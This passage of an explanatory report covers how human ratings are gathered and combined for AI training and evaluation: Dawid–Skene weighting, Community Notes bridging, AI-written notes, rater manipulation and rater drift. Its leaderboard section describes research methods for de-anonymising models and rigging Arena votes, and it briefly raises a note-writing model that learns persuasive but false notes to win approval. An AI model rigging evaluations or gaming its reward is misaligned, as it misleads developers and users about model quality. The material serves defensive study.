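| Give evidence about a fact | Clues | People with relevant knowledge | Usually the majority answer |
| Give evidence about community opinion | Part of the finding | A representative sample | The percentage |
| Exercise authority | Losing votes | A random, representative sample | Whatever rule is fair, often the majority answer |

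The role also determines which quality checks make sense. If there is one right answer, high agreement suggests that annotators are finding it. But a representative sample of people with different opinions should disagree, and a developer who removes the dissenters is no longer measuring the sample's opinions.

OpenAI's 2022 project openly used raters to extend its researchers' judgment, and the researchers screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic let its early crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne interprets this as asking them for evidence, but Anthropic's staff also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel, which introduced the staff's views.

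Unclear instructions are a bigger problem, because an annotator asked to choose the most "harmless" response may not know whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement rates in preference data. If so, some annotators who appear to disagree are answering different questions, and no method of combining their answers will fix that.

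### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine ratings, and it works well when raters make independent mistakes. But it gives careless raters the same weight as careful ones, and a group that is always outnumbered loses every time. Coyne calls this loss "majoritarian collapse" when the group's preferences should have counted.

The same thing can happen when each pair of responses has only one annotator. If 70% of annotators prefer formal answers and 30% prefer casual ones, the Bradley–Terry formula scores formal answers about 0.85 points higher. A language model trained to maximize that score will tend to give formal answers to everyone rather than to only 70% of users.

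The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to weight raters by their accuracy in 1979, for combining doctors' conflicting assessments of the same patients. The difficulty is that estimating each rater's accuracy requires the right answers, and finding the right answers requires knowing whom to trust. The Dawid–Skene model estimates both together:

1. The program takes the majority answer to each item as a first guess.
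2. It compares each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The accurate rater calls an answer inoffensive, and the other two call it offensive. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the answer is inoffensive is 80%, so the accurate rater outweighs the other two.

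The model can also correct for severity, because it estimates a separate error rate for each kind of item. A harsh rater might flag 95% of offensive answers but also 50% of inoffensive ones. A flag from this rater roughly doubles the odds that an answer is offensive. When the same rater calls an answer inoffensive, the odds that it is inoffensive rise tenfold.

This works only if each item has one true answer. Suppose ten raters judge 100 items, agree on half, and split seven to three on the rest, always with the same three in the minority. Measured against the majority, the seven are always right and the three are right half the time, which is no better than chance. A version of the model with one error rate per rater would therefore give the three no weight. If two of them then disagreed with one of the seven about a new item, the model would choose the one rater's answer, even though the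 two would win a majority vote. Ignoring the three is reasonable if they are careless, but not if they hold a different opinion.

Dawid–Skene also needs several raters per item, but many preference datasets have only one. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, these include Anthropic's early dataset and PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 annotators.

### How Community Notes scores a note

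X's Community Notes system treats disagreement as partly a difference in viewpoint. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core algorithm then assumes that

$$\text{predicted rating} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency (how generously they rate notes in general), and $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, $f_u$, by the note's viewpoint, $f_n$. It is positive when the two lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

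The program uses no information about anyone's politics. It sets all of these numbers to bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones, so people who tend to rate the same notes alike end up with similar viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the program covers about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters and recalculates the numbers every hour. A note is shown only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some other checks.

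A simplified example has raters of average leniency, half of the viewpoints at +1 and half at −1, and an overall mean of 0.17:

| | Rating from the +1 side | Rating from the −1 side | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 | Yes |

For note A, the formula gives 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.50 = 1 for one side and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.50 = 0 for the other, which matches every rating exactly. It would still match if the approving side had 900 raters and the other side had 100. Both notes would then have an average rating of 0.9, but X would show only note B, and another thousand raters from the approving side wouldn't help note A.

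The example leaves out regularization, a penalty that pulls scores toward zero until there is enough evidence. Laprevotte calculates that for helpfulness, the penalty works like adding about nine imaginary ratings from people who found the note no more helpful than average. Note B would need 11 real ratings to reach 0.40, and a note that would score 0.50 without the penalty would need 36. The penalty is five times as strong on helpfulness as on viewpoint, so when either could explain a note's approval, the program tends to attribute it to viewpoint. An extra favorable rating from a rater who shares the note's viewpoint can even lower its score.

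Community Notes excludes raters whose ratings too often disagree with its final decisions. It gives the remaining raters equal influence once it has accounted for viewpoint, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. They propose adding a measure of each rater's quality, which would do some of what Dawid–Skene does.

### Few notes and long delays

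X publishes few of the notes people propose. Laprevotte counted 857,256 notes written between November 10, 2025, and August 30, 2026, of which X published 91,670, or 10.7%. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports 8.3% for January 2021 to January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, reported publishing about 6%. The journalist Alexios Mantzarlis found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked (*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, 2026).

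In late 2025, X added a second scoring method that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Some notes still take a long time to publish. Among 69,074 published notes that Laprevotte examined, one in ten took at least 35.6 hours.

Notes go unpublished partly because raters disagree and partly because too few people rate them. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold. About a third had good enough ratings on average, but too few of them. Many of these notes will never get more, since 44% of the older ones received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

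The shortage is getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. This implies that total ratings barely grew. Notes in small languages are the least likely to get enough raters. A paper titled *Community Notes* (2025) found that 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes had no note rated helpful.

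Missing ratings can keep helpful notes from being published even when every rater is honest. Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were really helpful. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With 20,000 notes and a realistic, uneven spread of ratings, it left more than 40% unpublished in every condition they tried, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency. The notes in the larger simulations also varied more in quality, so missing ratings may not explain the whole gap.

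X could probably publish more notes without much loss of quality. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X published earlier. Using this rule alongside X's own decisions would have increased the number of published notes by 39%. When X asked randomly chosen users to rate notes, they rated the added notes "helpful" 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X published. However, the rule would make it easier for a few accounts to get a bad note published.

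A preference-data project could assign each item to several annotators from each side, but it would first need enough of their past ratings to estimate their viewpoints.

### How much annotators differ

Bridging is worth this trouble only if annotators disagree in patterns and not just at random. They clearly do on some topics. In 2022, Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

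The evidence on everyday chatbot requests comes mainly from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a project at Meta. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, totaling 15,000 people, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests, such as asking for travel tips, and chose among four responses. For most requests, the researchers prepared three of the four responses to differ along one of two scales from research on values around the world. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to personal autonomy.

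People differed a lot within every country, so training one model per country wouldn't be enough to capture the differences. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Almost all of each model's answers were secular and favored autonomy, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person saw only about 14 requests on these two scales, so even random choices would have produced a range of scores. The main analysis also left out cases where someone picked the fourth response, an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The finding about the models is stronger, because all 21 leaned the same way.

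Annotators can't express some of their preferences because the models' responses are too similar. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would prefer a secular one. If both responses in a pair are secular, the preference label can't show who wanted a religious reply, and no way of combining labels will recover that information. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, compared with 60% when they asked the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" all at once.

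Varying the responses made a large difference to training. The researchers had an AI judge label responses as though it held a particular set of values, then trained models on those labels. With ordinary sampling, the trained models expressed the chosen values hardly more than the originals did. With varied responses, they won roughly 70–90% of comparisons with the originals. The experiment shows that varied responses make preferences easier to learn, but because the same AI judge scored the results, it doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting models.

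The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten annotators compared the same responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how their opinions differ. In 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice.

### Bridging in a reward model

A developer could apply bridging to preference labels by adding a viewpoint term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

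$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(s_A - s_B) + f_u (g_A - g_B)]}}$$

Each response now has a score $s$ that is the same for everyone and a viewpoint $g$ whose effect depends on the annotator's $f_u$. The formula needs no term for leniency, since a lenient annotator is lenient toward both responses. The developer would train the language model on $s$ alone.

The main advantage is that the result depends less on who happens to do the labeling. Suppose annotators with viewpoint +1 choose response A 90% of the time and those with viewpoint −1 choose it 30% of the time. In the standard formula, the outcome depends on the mix of annotators:

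| Annotators | Share choosing A | Standard score gap | Gap with the viewpoint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% from the +1 side | 84% | A ahead by 1.66 | A ahead by 0.67 |
| 90% from the −1 side | 36% | B ahead by 0.58 | A ahead by 0.67 |

This would have been useful to a project like OpenAssistant, whose volunteers seem to have been mostly young men. But it requires enough labels from each annotator to estimate their viewpoint. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment but only 19 in PRISM.

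Bridging also makes sense if the purpose of annotators' ratings is to provide evidence of quality. People who usually disagree are less likely to share a mistake, so a response that both sides like is more likely to be good. Bridging doesn't correct for preferences that both sides share, such as a preference for long answers.

Critics of bridging worry most about statements that are true but divisive. Suppose a note correctly says who won an election, and half of the raters believe that the election was rigged. If those raters give the note 0 and the others give it 1, it gets the same 0.33 as note A and stays hidden. A false note that appeals to only one side would also get 0.33. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI program to write notes about election rumors, and *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) lists "consensus has its limits" as one of the lessons.

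Bridging can also hide the views of small minorities, because the viewpoint scale reflects the biggest division among raters. Suppose a note mocks a dialect spoken by 5% of raters, who are spread evenly across the two main sides. They rate the note 0 and everyone else rates it 0.9. The average on each side is 0.855, so the note's helpfulness is about 0.69 and X shows it. Either main side can come close to vetoing a note, but a small group has no more protection than it would under a majority vote.

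X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot usually has to reply. If every clear answer to a question offends one side, a reward model that uses bridging will score a vague answer higher than the clear ones.

These objections are strongest when a developer uses bridging for everything. Coyne recommends dividing annotation by the kind of question. A developer could ask knowledgeable people whether a drug dose is correct, survey a community about what it finds offensive, and let its own staff choose the chatbot's tone. Bridging would best suit questions where broad acceptance is the goal.

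People can also disagree about which questions to treat as questions of fact. Coyne accepts that there is a fact about who won the 2020 US election, but would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won or decline to answer. Someone worried about true but divisive statements would probably want to treat that as a question of fact.

### Training models on community ratings

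Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed training language models to write notes that pass the bridging test. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The software would combine those predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness, $i_n$, and use that estimate as the reward. A draft that only one side was likely to approve would get a low reward.

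Li and colleagues recognized that a model could learn to do this by writing notes that are persuasive but false, or by writing in a bland style that offends nobody. They suggested also rewarding notes that take a new approach, and giving human raters AI tools that generate arguments for and against a note. They wanted people to keep making the final decision, but warned that AI writers could produce more notes than people could rate.

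X's Community Writer now uses several models, including one trained on community ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own team, describes this model as a version of Grok trained on information about what people had found helpful in the past. The paper doesn't describe the training in enough detail to show how closely it follows the 2025 proposal.

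In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of all ratings. In September 2026, X was showing 86% more new notes a day than just before it admitted AI writers a year earlier. Of the posts with a helpful note, 30% had notes only from people.

These results show that the notes win approval, which is what X trained the model to do, but not that they are accurate. A 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out before X allowed AI writers. Repeating that kind of check on AI-written notes would test whether the model has learned to write accurate notes or just convincing ones.

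Human comments can improve a draft before people rate it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 notes that an AI drafted and then revised in response to users' suggestions. The revisions made the notes more helpful, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, partly because too few people took part.

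To save raters' time, the Community Writer also predicts how they will rate notes. It discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. It checks early ratings every minute and deletes notes that appear to be failing, sometimes after only three. People still decide which of the remaining notes X shows, but past ratings increasingly determine which notes they judge. If a note is useful mainly to a small group, the software may delete it before many of that group have seen it.

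## Strategic and careless raters

When software acts on only a few early ratings, as X's does with AI-written notes, a few dishonest votes can decide what other raters ever see. Raters can mislead a site or an AI developer in at least four ways:

- **Careless clicking.** The rater votes without reading, so the votes are close to random.
- **Rating for reward.** The rater wants pay, points or status and votes in whatever way earns the most.
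- **Rating to promote a view.** The rater marks items up or down according to which side they help.
- **Coordinated rating.** One person votes through several accounts, or a group agrees to vote alike.

Careless votes do less harm than the same number of votes from people committed to one side, because careless votes don't favor either side. Suppose an AI model wins 60% of honest comparisons against a rival. If a tenth of the votes came from people clicking at random, it would win 59%, since random votes pull every result toward 50%. If a tenth came from people who always vote for it, it would win 64%.

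### Gaming karma on Slashdot

Slashdot users learned early to work for karma. Boing Boing's *Gaming the community* (2002) mentions "karma-whoring" on Slashdot and quotes a commentator's warning that rules sometimes "create a game" as a dangerous side effect.

In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, Liraz Siri describes deliberately trying to earn high comment scores on Slashdot. Siri revived an account from 1998, suspecting that moderators favored old-timers, and paid $5 for a subscription that showed stories before other users could see them, which left time to draft a comment and post it among the first. Six of seven comments reached the maximum score of 5, and the other reached 4. Siri's karma went from neutral to excellent in 48 hours. The easiest method was to find and post a few relevant links, which moderators rewarded as "Informative".

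Seven comments with no comparison group aren't enough to tell which trick mattered, though Lampe and Resnick also found that early comments got far more attention. The moderators may all have been honest. Siri exploited what they noticed and liked, and a check on their fairness would have found nothing wrong.

Multiple accounts are a more direct threat to the ratings. In *The birth of Anonymous Hero*, the Slashdot user sllort compared karma to levels in an online role-playing game and advised readers to build up as many separate accounts as they could. The extra accounts were meant as backups in case someone destroyed the karma of one, not for moderating. But Slashdot gave moderation points to accounts, so a person with ten eligible accounts could expect to moderate about ten times as often as a person with one.

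### A campaign against a Community Note

Someone with enough followers can organize raters without using fake accounts. Columbia University's Tow Center documented a case on X in CJR's *Get Noted* (2025). An account called Shadow of Ezra posted that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine, a claim for which there is no credible evidence. A Community Note refuting the claim earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note lost its status and disappeared from the post.

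The Tow Center found at least twenty other requests like this from Shadow of Ezra and one other channel. The case shows that people try to bring notes down, but the timing doesn't prove that the subscribers succeeded, because a note attracts more ratings once it is visible and some notes lose their status without any campaign.

### Why a minority can defeat a filter based on agreement

Truong and colleagues added bad raters to their simulations of Community Notes to see how many it could withstand. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. The bad raters didn't coordinate, and they rated unhelpful notes normally but marked down any note good enough to publish.

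When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. When the bad raters did it only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

X's filter for unreliable raters, which should prevent this, drops anyone whose ratings match the system's final decisions less than two thirds of the time. It caught most bad raters when they were fairly few, but it failed at about the same point as the rest of the system. The final decisions come from the ratings, so once the bad raters had changed the decisions, their own ratings matched them.

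As a simplified example of how this happens, suppose a site publishes a note if at least 85% of its raters call it helpful, and half of all notes are good. Honest raters judge 95% of notes correctly. Bad raters judge poor notes as honest raters do, but call every good note unhelpful.

| Share of bad raters | "Helpful" ratings on a good note | Good notes published? | Honest raters match the decisions | Bad raters match the decisions |
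|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 87.4% | Yes | 95% | 47.5% |
| 12% | 83.6% | No | 50% | 97.5% |

A two-thirds rule removes the bad raters and keeps the honest ones when 8% of raters are bad. At 12%, it does the opposite, even though each rater's accuracy is the same in both rows.

The bad raters don't need a majority in this example because a note needs nearly everyone's approval, though they would need more people to defeat a simple majority vote. But any audit that scores raters by their agreement with the group has the same weakness, since it measures how typical a rater is. If most of a developer's annotators favor confident answers, an annotator who checks the facts will look unreliable. To find out who is right, the developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as items with known answers.

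Truong and colleagues also simulated bad raters who marked down only helpful notes that leaned to one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, they blocked essentially all of those notes and left the other side's alone. In other simulations, where raters were polarized or chose notes according to their leanings, as few as 5% bad raters could block 90% of the targeted notes. X might notice if one side's notes suddenly stopped appearing, but only if it knew which side each note was on, and the algorithm's estimates of that can be inaccurate.

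The 12% figure is approximate, because the researchers ran each combination of settings only once in that test. The simulated bad raters could also tell which notes were helpful, while real ones would make mistakes. But raters don't have to be malicious to have this effect, since a group that honestly misjudges good notes in the same way would move the consensus just as far.

### Pushing weak notes over the threshold

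Dishonest raters can also try to get a bad note published. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied this in *Gaming Consensus* using a copy of X's public data. They found a coordinated group could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings, or 7.0% under more cautious assumptions. The group could not do this to any of the notes with the very lowest scores.

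These figures apply only to the core formula. X has other safeguards, including software that looks for accounts that tend to rate the same notes the same way. X also recalculates notes' scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does badly on this test needs more ratings.

After the study, X added a check that uses only ratings it requests from people it selects. Contributors can still rate any note they like, but X doesn't show a note as helpful if its score from the requested ratings differs too much from its overall score. A group that floods the open ratings can't make X select its members for the requested ones. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of users, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

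As they describe it, this check can only keep a note from appearing, so it would not have restored the note about Jacqueline Kennedy.

### Rigging votes on AI leaderboards

On the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names and combines all users' votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. AI companies have a strong reason to care about these votes because they advertise their positions in the ranking. Other people bet on those positions. Struct lists a market on which company would have the top model at the end of 2025, with 12,396 traders and $6 million in trades.

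The main protection is that users don't know whose answers they are judging. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this protection is weak. With well-chosen prompts, simple software could tell a particular model's answers from those of other models more than 95% of the time. They then estimated, on a simulated copy of the leaderboard, how much work it would take to move a model up:

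| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because Arena chooses the models at random. An attacker who wants to promote one model has to go through dozens of comparisons for each one that includes it.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could avoid much of this waste. A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own, so votes in comparisons that don't include the model can still improve its rank. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred rigged votes were enough to do this.

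In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added strategic votes to about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20 places, and gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000, or 2% of the real total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2% there would be something like 100,000 votes. These results also assume that attackers can recognize the models, and the researchers' own method for doing so was much less reliable for commercial models than for open ones.

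They also found a way to bias the ranking with honest votes. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when they added copies of real votes on prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did relatively well. A search for dishonest voters would miss this, because the bias comes from the choice of prompts. Arena could counter it by giving each language equal weight, but attackers could then pick some other category, such as math or creative writing.

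It is unclear whether anyone has done any of this for real. Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts, but that was in early 2025, and successful attempts might go unnoticed. In October 2024, Zhao, Rush and Goyal sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got past its bot detection (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024). They voted only for ties, to avoid affecting the results.

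Rigged votes could also influence the models themselves. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. Developers who train on feedback from their own chatbot's users face a similar risk, and a small group can skew the ratings because so few users rate answers. Suppose 100,000 people receive an answer about a politician, and 1,000 of them rate it, with 800 thumbs up and 200 down. If 600 of the politician's opponents, who make up less than 1% of recipients, also give it a thumbs down, approval falls from 80% to 50%.

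### Careless annotators and pasted answers

Paid annotators usually have no stake in which model wins, but they have a reason to finish quickly. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and AI models interpret the word "they", discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, mainly because of inattention. The researchers had to pay all 41, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost less, at $68.75. This was one small project with little vetting, and others may do much better.

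Nobody knows what share of votes on open sites is careless, so Zhao and colleagues tried several rates on 55,000 Arena votes. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one of the three models they checked up five places and another down five, and left the third where it was. Much of this is probably chance, since the two models moved in opposite directions, and chance would matter less with more votes. When they instead rigged 10% of the votes in a model's favor, each of the three rose at least four places.

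Careless votes are hard to spot because thoughtful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions on qualities such as reasoning and organization. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, but their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to a kappa of 0.27. A developer who dropped annotators for disagreeing this much would lose careful ones too. The researchers suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

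Many annotators can now ask a chatbot, which is quicker than clicking at random. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write text, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. The figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some less experienced researchers had missed them. Nine respondents to the survey itself admitted using AI for some of their answers.

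The 44% is a share of researchers, not responses. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of workers used AI to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the Prolific platform said they had used it for open-ended questions. Neither figure means that a third of answers came from AI, since a worker might use it only occasionally.

Researchers mostly noticed pasted answers by their style or by how fast they arrived. A preference label has no writing style, so an annotator who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better, waits a minute and clicks "A" leaves almost nothing to detect.

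Annotators who copy a chatbot may look better than their colleagues. Suppose a third of annotators copy the verdicts of the same chatbot, and the rest judge for themselves. Two people who judge for themselves agree 65% of the time, and each agrees with the chatbot 65% of the time. On average, an honest annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague on 65% of items, while one who copies the chatbot agrees on about 77%. A developer who gave bonuses for agreement would be paying people to copy the chatbot, and the labels would record the chatbot's biases as human preferences.

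### Comparing the defenses

**Rationing votes** limits what each account can do, as Slashdot's five points did. It works against a single fanatic or one fast, careless clicker, but someone with several accounts can get around it by adding more. If Arena allowed each account 100 comparisons a day, 70 accounts could make the 206,000 needed to move a model from fifth to first in about a month. Rationing also doesn't stop a crowd like Shadow of Ezra's subscribers, who can each cast one vote.

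**Identity checks** make those extra accounts harder to create. X requires contributors to verify a phone number from a trusted carrier, and Huang and colleagues recommended that Arena make voters log in. Both measures exclude some honest people, and users may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. A minimum account age also helps, but Siri's account from 1998 would have met it. Identity checks also don't stop real people who follow a campaign's instructions.

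**Assigning items at random** is the best defense against targeting. Suppose five of a developer's 1,000 annotators agree to rig the result for one pair of responses, and three annotators judge each pair. If annotators can choose their pairs, three of the five can cast all the votes on it. If software assigns pairs at random, the chance that two or more of them get that pair is about 1 in 17,000. Chatbot developers can get the same protection by asking a random sample of users for feedback. In the politician example, a random sample of 1,000 users would include only about six of the 600 opponents.

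Random assignment doesn't reduce the number of careless labels, because an annotator who clicks at random does so on whatever pairs arrive. It does spread those labels evenly, so they are less likely to ruin any one item. Random assignment also can't stop an annotator who marks down every answer with a certain political slant.

Assigning items to raters won't prevent even targeting if they can recognize what they are judging and skip the rest, as they can on Arena. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that leaderboards stop users from viewing many comparisons without voting. A developer collecting preference data can remove names and other obvious clues to which model wrote a response, and track how often each annotator skips. Annotators still need a way to decline a pair they can't judge, or they will have to guess.

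**Pay rules** are the main defense against carelessness, but they can also cause it. At $0.50 per comparison, an annotator who spends three minutes on each earns $10 an hour, while one who clicks every 15 seconds earns $120. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but it doesn't make anyone read closely. Rejecting work or withholding pay over suspected AI use may penalize innocent workers, because the signs are so unreliable. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written responses, 17 had rejected submissions and 7 had withheld payment.

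Rewarding raters for agreeing with the final result encourages them to copy it. Community Notes prevents this by counting a rating toward a contributor's record only if it came before the note had a verdict. Contributors can still guess the verdict and rate to match it.

**Secrecy** makes all kinds of strategic rating harder. A rater who doesn't know which items are tests has to take all of them seriously. It can also help to hide when new models will arrive. About 20% of the responses Zhao and colleagues received from Arena came from a model family that its developer released two days later, so someone who knew the timing could find a new model far more often than usual. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that Arena told developers when testing of their models began and under what alias, which may have made manipulation easier.

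A site can look for attackers by comparing each user's votes with the usual pattern, but attackers can avoid detection by using the published ranking to vote normally on the models they don't care about. Huang and colleagues tested keeping the exact scores secret and publishing slightly altered ones, which makes attackers who copy them easier to detect. Larger alterations caught more attackers but also made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

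X publishes the Community Notes code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Anyone planning to manipulate the system can study these files, but Truong and colleagues also used them to find out how the filter fails. AI developers who keep their annotation data private are harder to attack this way, but outsiders can't check the data for flaws the developers missed.

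## Changes in raters' standards over time

Honest and careful raters can still produce misleading scores if their standards change. Suppose the average rating of a chatbot's answers falls from 4.0 to 3.7 in a month. The answers may have become worse, an annotator may have grown stricter, stricter annotators may have joined, or everyone's expectations of a good answer may have changed. The average alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

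### When severity matters

The simplest model of a rating adds three things together:

$$\text{score} = \text{item quality} + \text{rater severity} + \text{noise}$$

In this formula, severity is negative for a strict rater and positive for a lenient one. Suppose response A deserves a 4 and response B a 3. On average, a rater with a severity of −0.5 will give them 3.5 and 2.5, and a rater with a severity of +0.5 will give them 4.5 and 3.5. Both raters put A one point ahead, so severity cancels when one rater compares two responses. It cancels even if the rater becomes stricter from month to month, as long as the change affects both responses equally. But if the strict rater scores only A and the lenient rater scores only B, both responses will average 3.5.

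A change in what a rater values does not cancel out when the rater compares two responses. Suppose response A is one point more accurate than response B, and B is one point warmer than A. In January a rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and warmth a weight of 0.5, so A is 1 point ahead and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance that the rater will choose it. By June the weights have reversed, and the chance falls to 27%. A reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from both months would score the two responses equally, which would not match the rater's preferences in either month.

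Severity also matters when annotators judge a single response against a fixed standard, such as whether it is harmful. A stricter annotator will mark more responses as harmful, and this difference doesn't cancel out as it can when annotators compare two responses.

### Evidence from exam marking

Exam boards have studied drift for decades, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on when someone marked the essay. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes between raters who gradually depart from the agreed criteria within one scoring session and raters who apply the criteria differently in different sessions.

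Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen studied 16 raters who marked children's writing over seven days. According to ACER's tutorial *The Analysis of Rater Effects*, which uses data from their research, two randomly chosen raters marked each of 8,296 scripts, and the second didn't see the first one's marks. In their 2000 paper, Congdon and McQueen reported that 10 of the 16 raters were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first. They concluded that a single estimate of each rater's severity was a doubtful basis for correcting students' marks.

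Raters can change in other ways too. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analyzed marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American high school students take for college credit. Some raters' accuracy changed as the marking went on, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. For example, a rater who starts to avoid the highest and lowest marks shrinks the gap between good and bad essays, and adding a constant to all of that rater's marks would not restore it.

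Corrections for severity can also go out of date. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* found that, on a clinical skills exam for American doctors, corrections based on raters' earlier severity lost value over the following months and could eventually do more harm than good. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed raters on a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters' severity and consistency were too unstable to predict easily from one exam to the next.

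Individual raters' standards can drift without changing the final results much. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company describing its own research, but the result is plausible because changes in opposite directions partly cancel and a student's total comes from many questions. A preference-data project with a few annotators has less of this protection.

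### A stricter reviewer at micro1

A change of raters can hide a real improvement. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a company that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Between March and August 2026, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays, interruptions and sound quality. Reviewer A worked alone until May 21. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each batch. The third reviewer scored only part of one batch.

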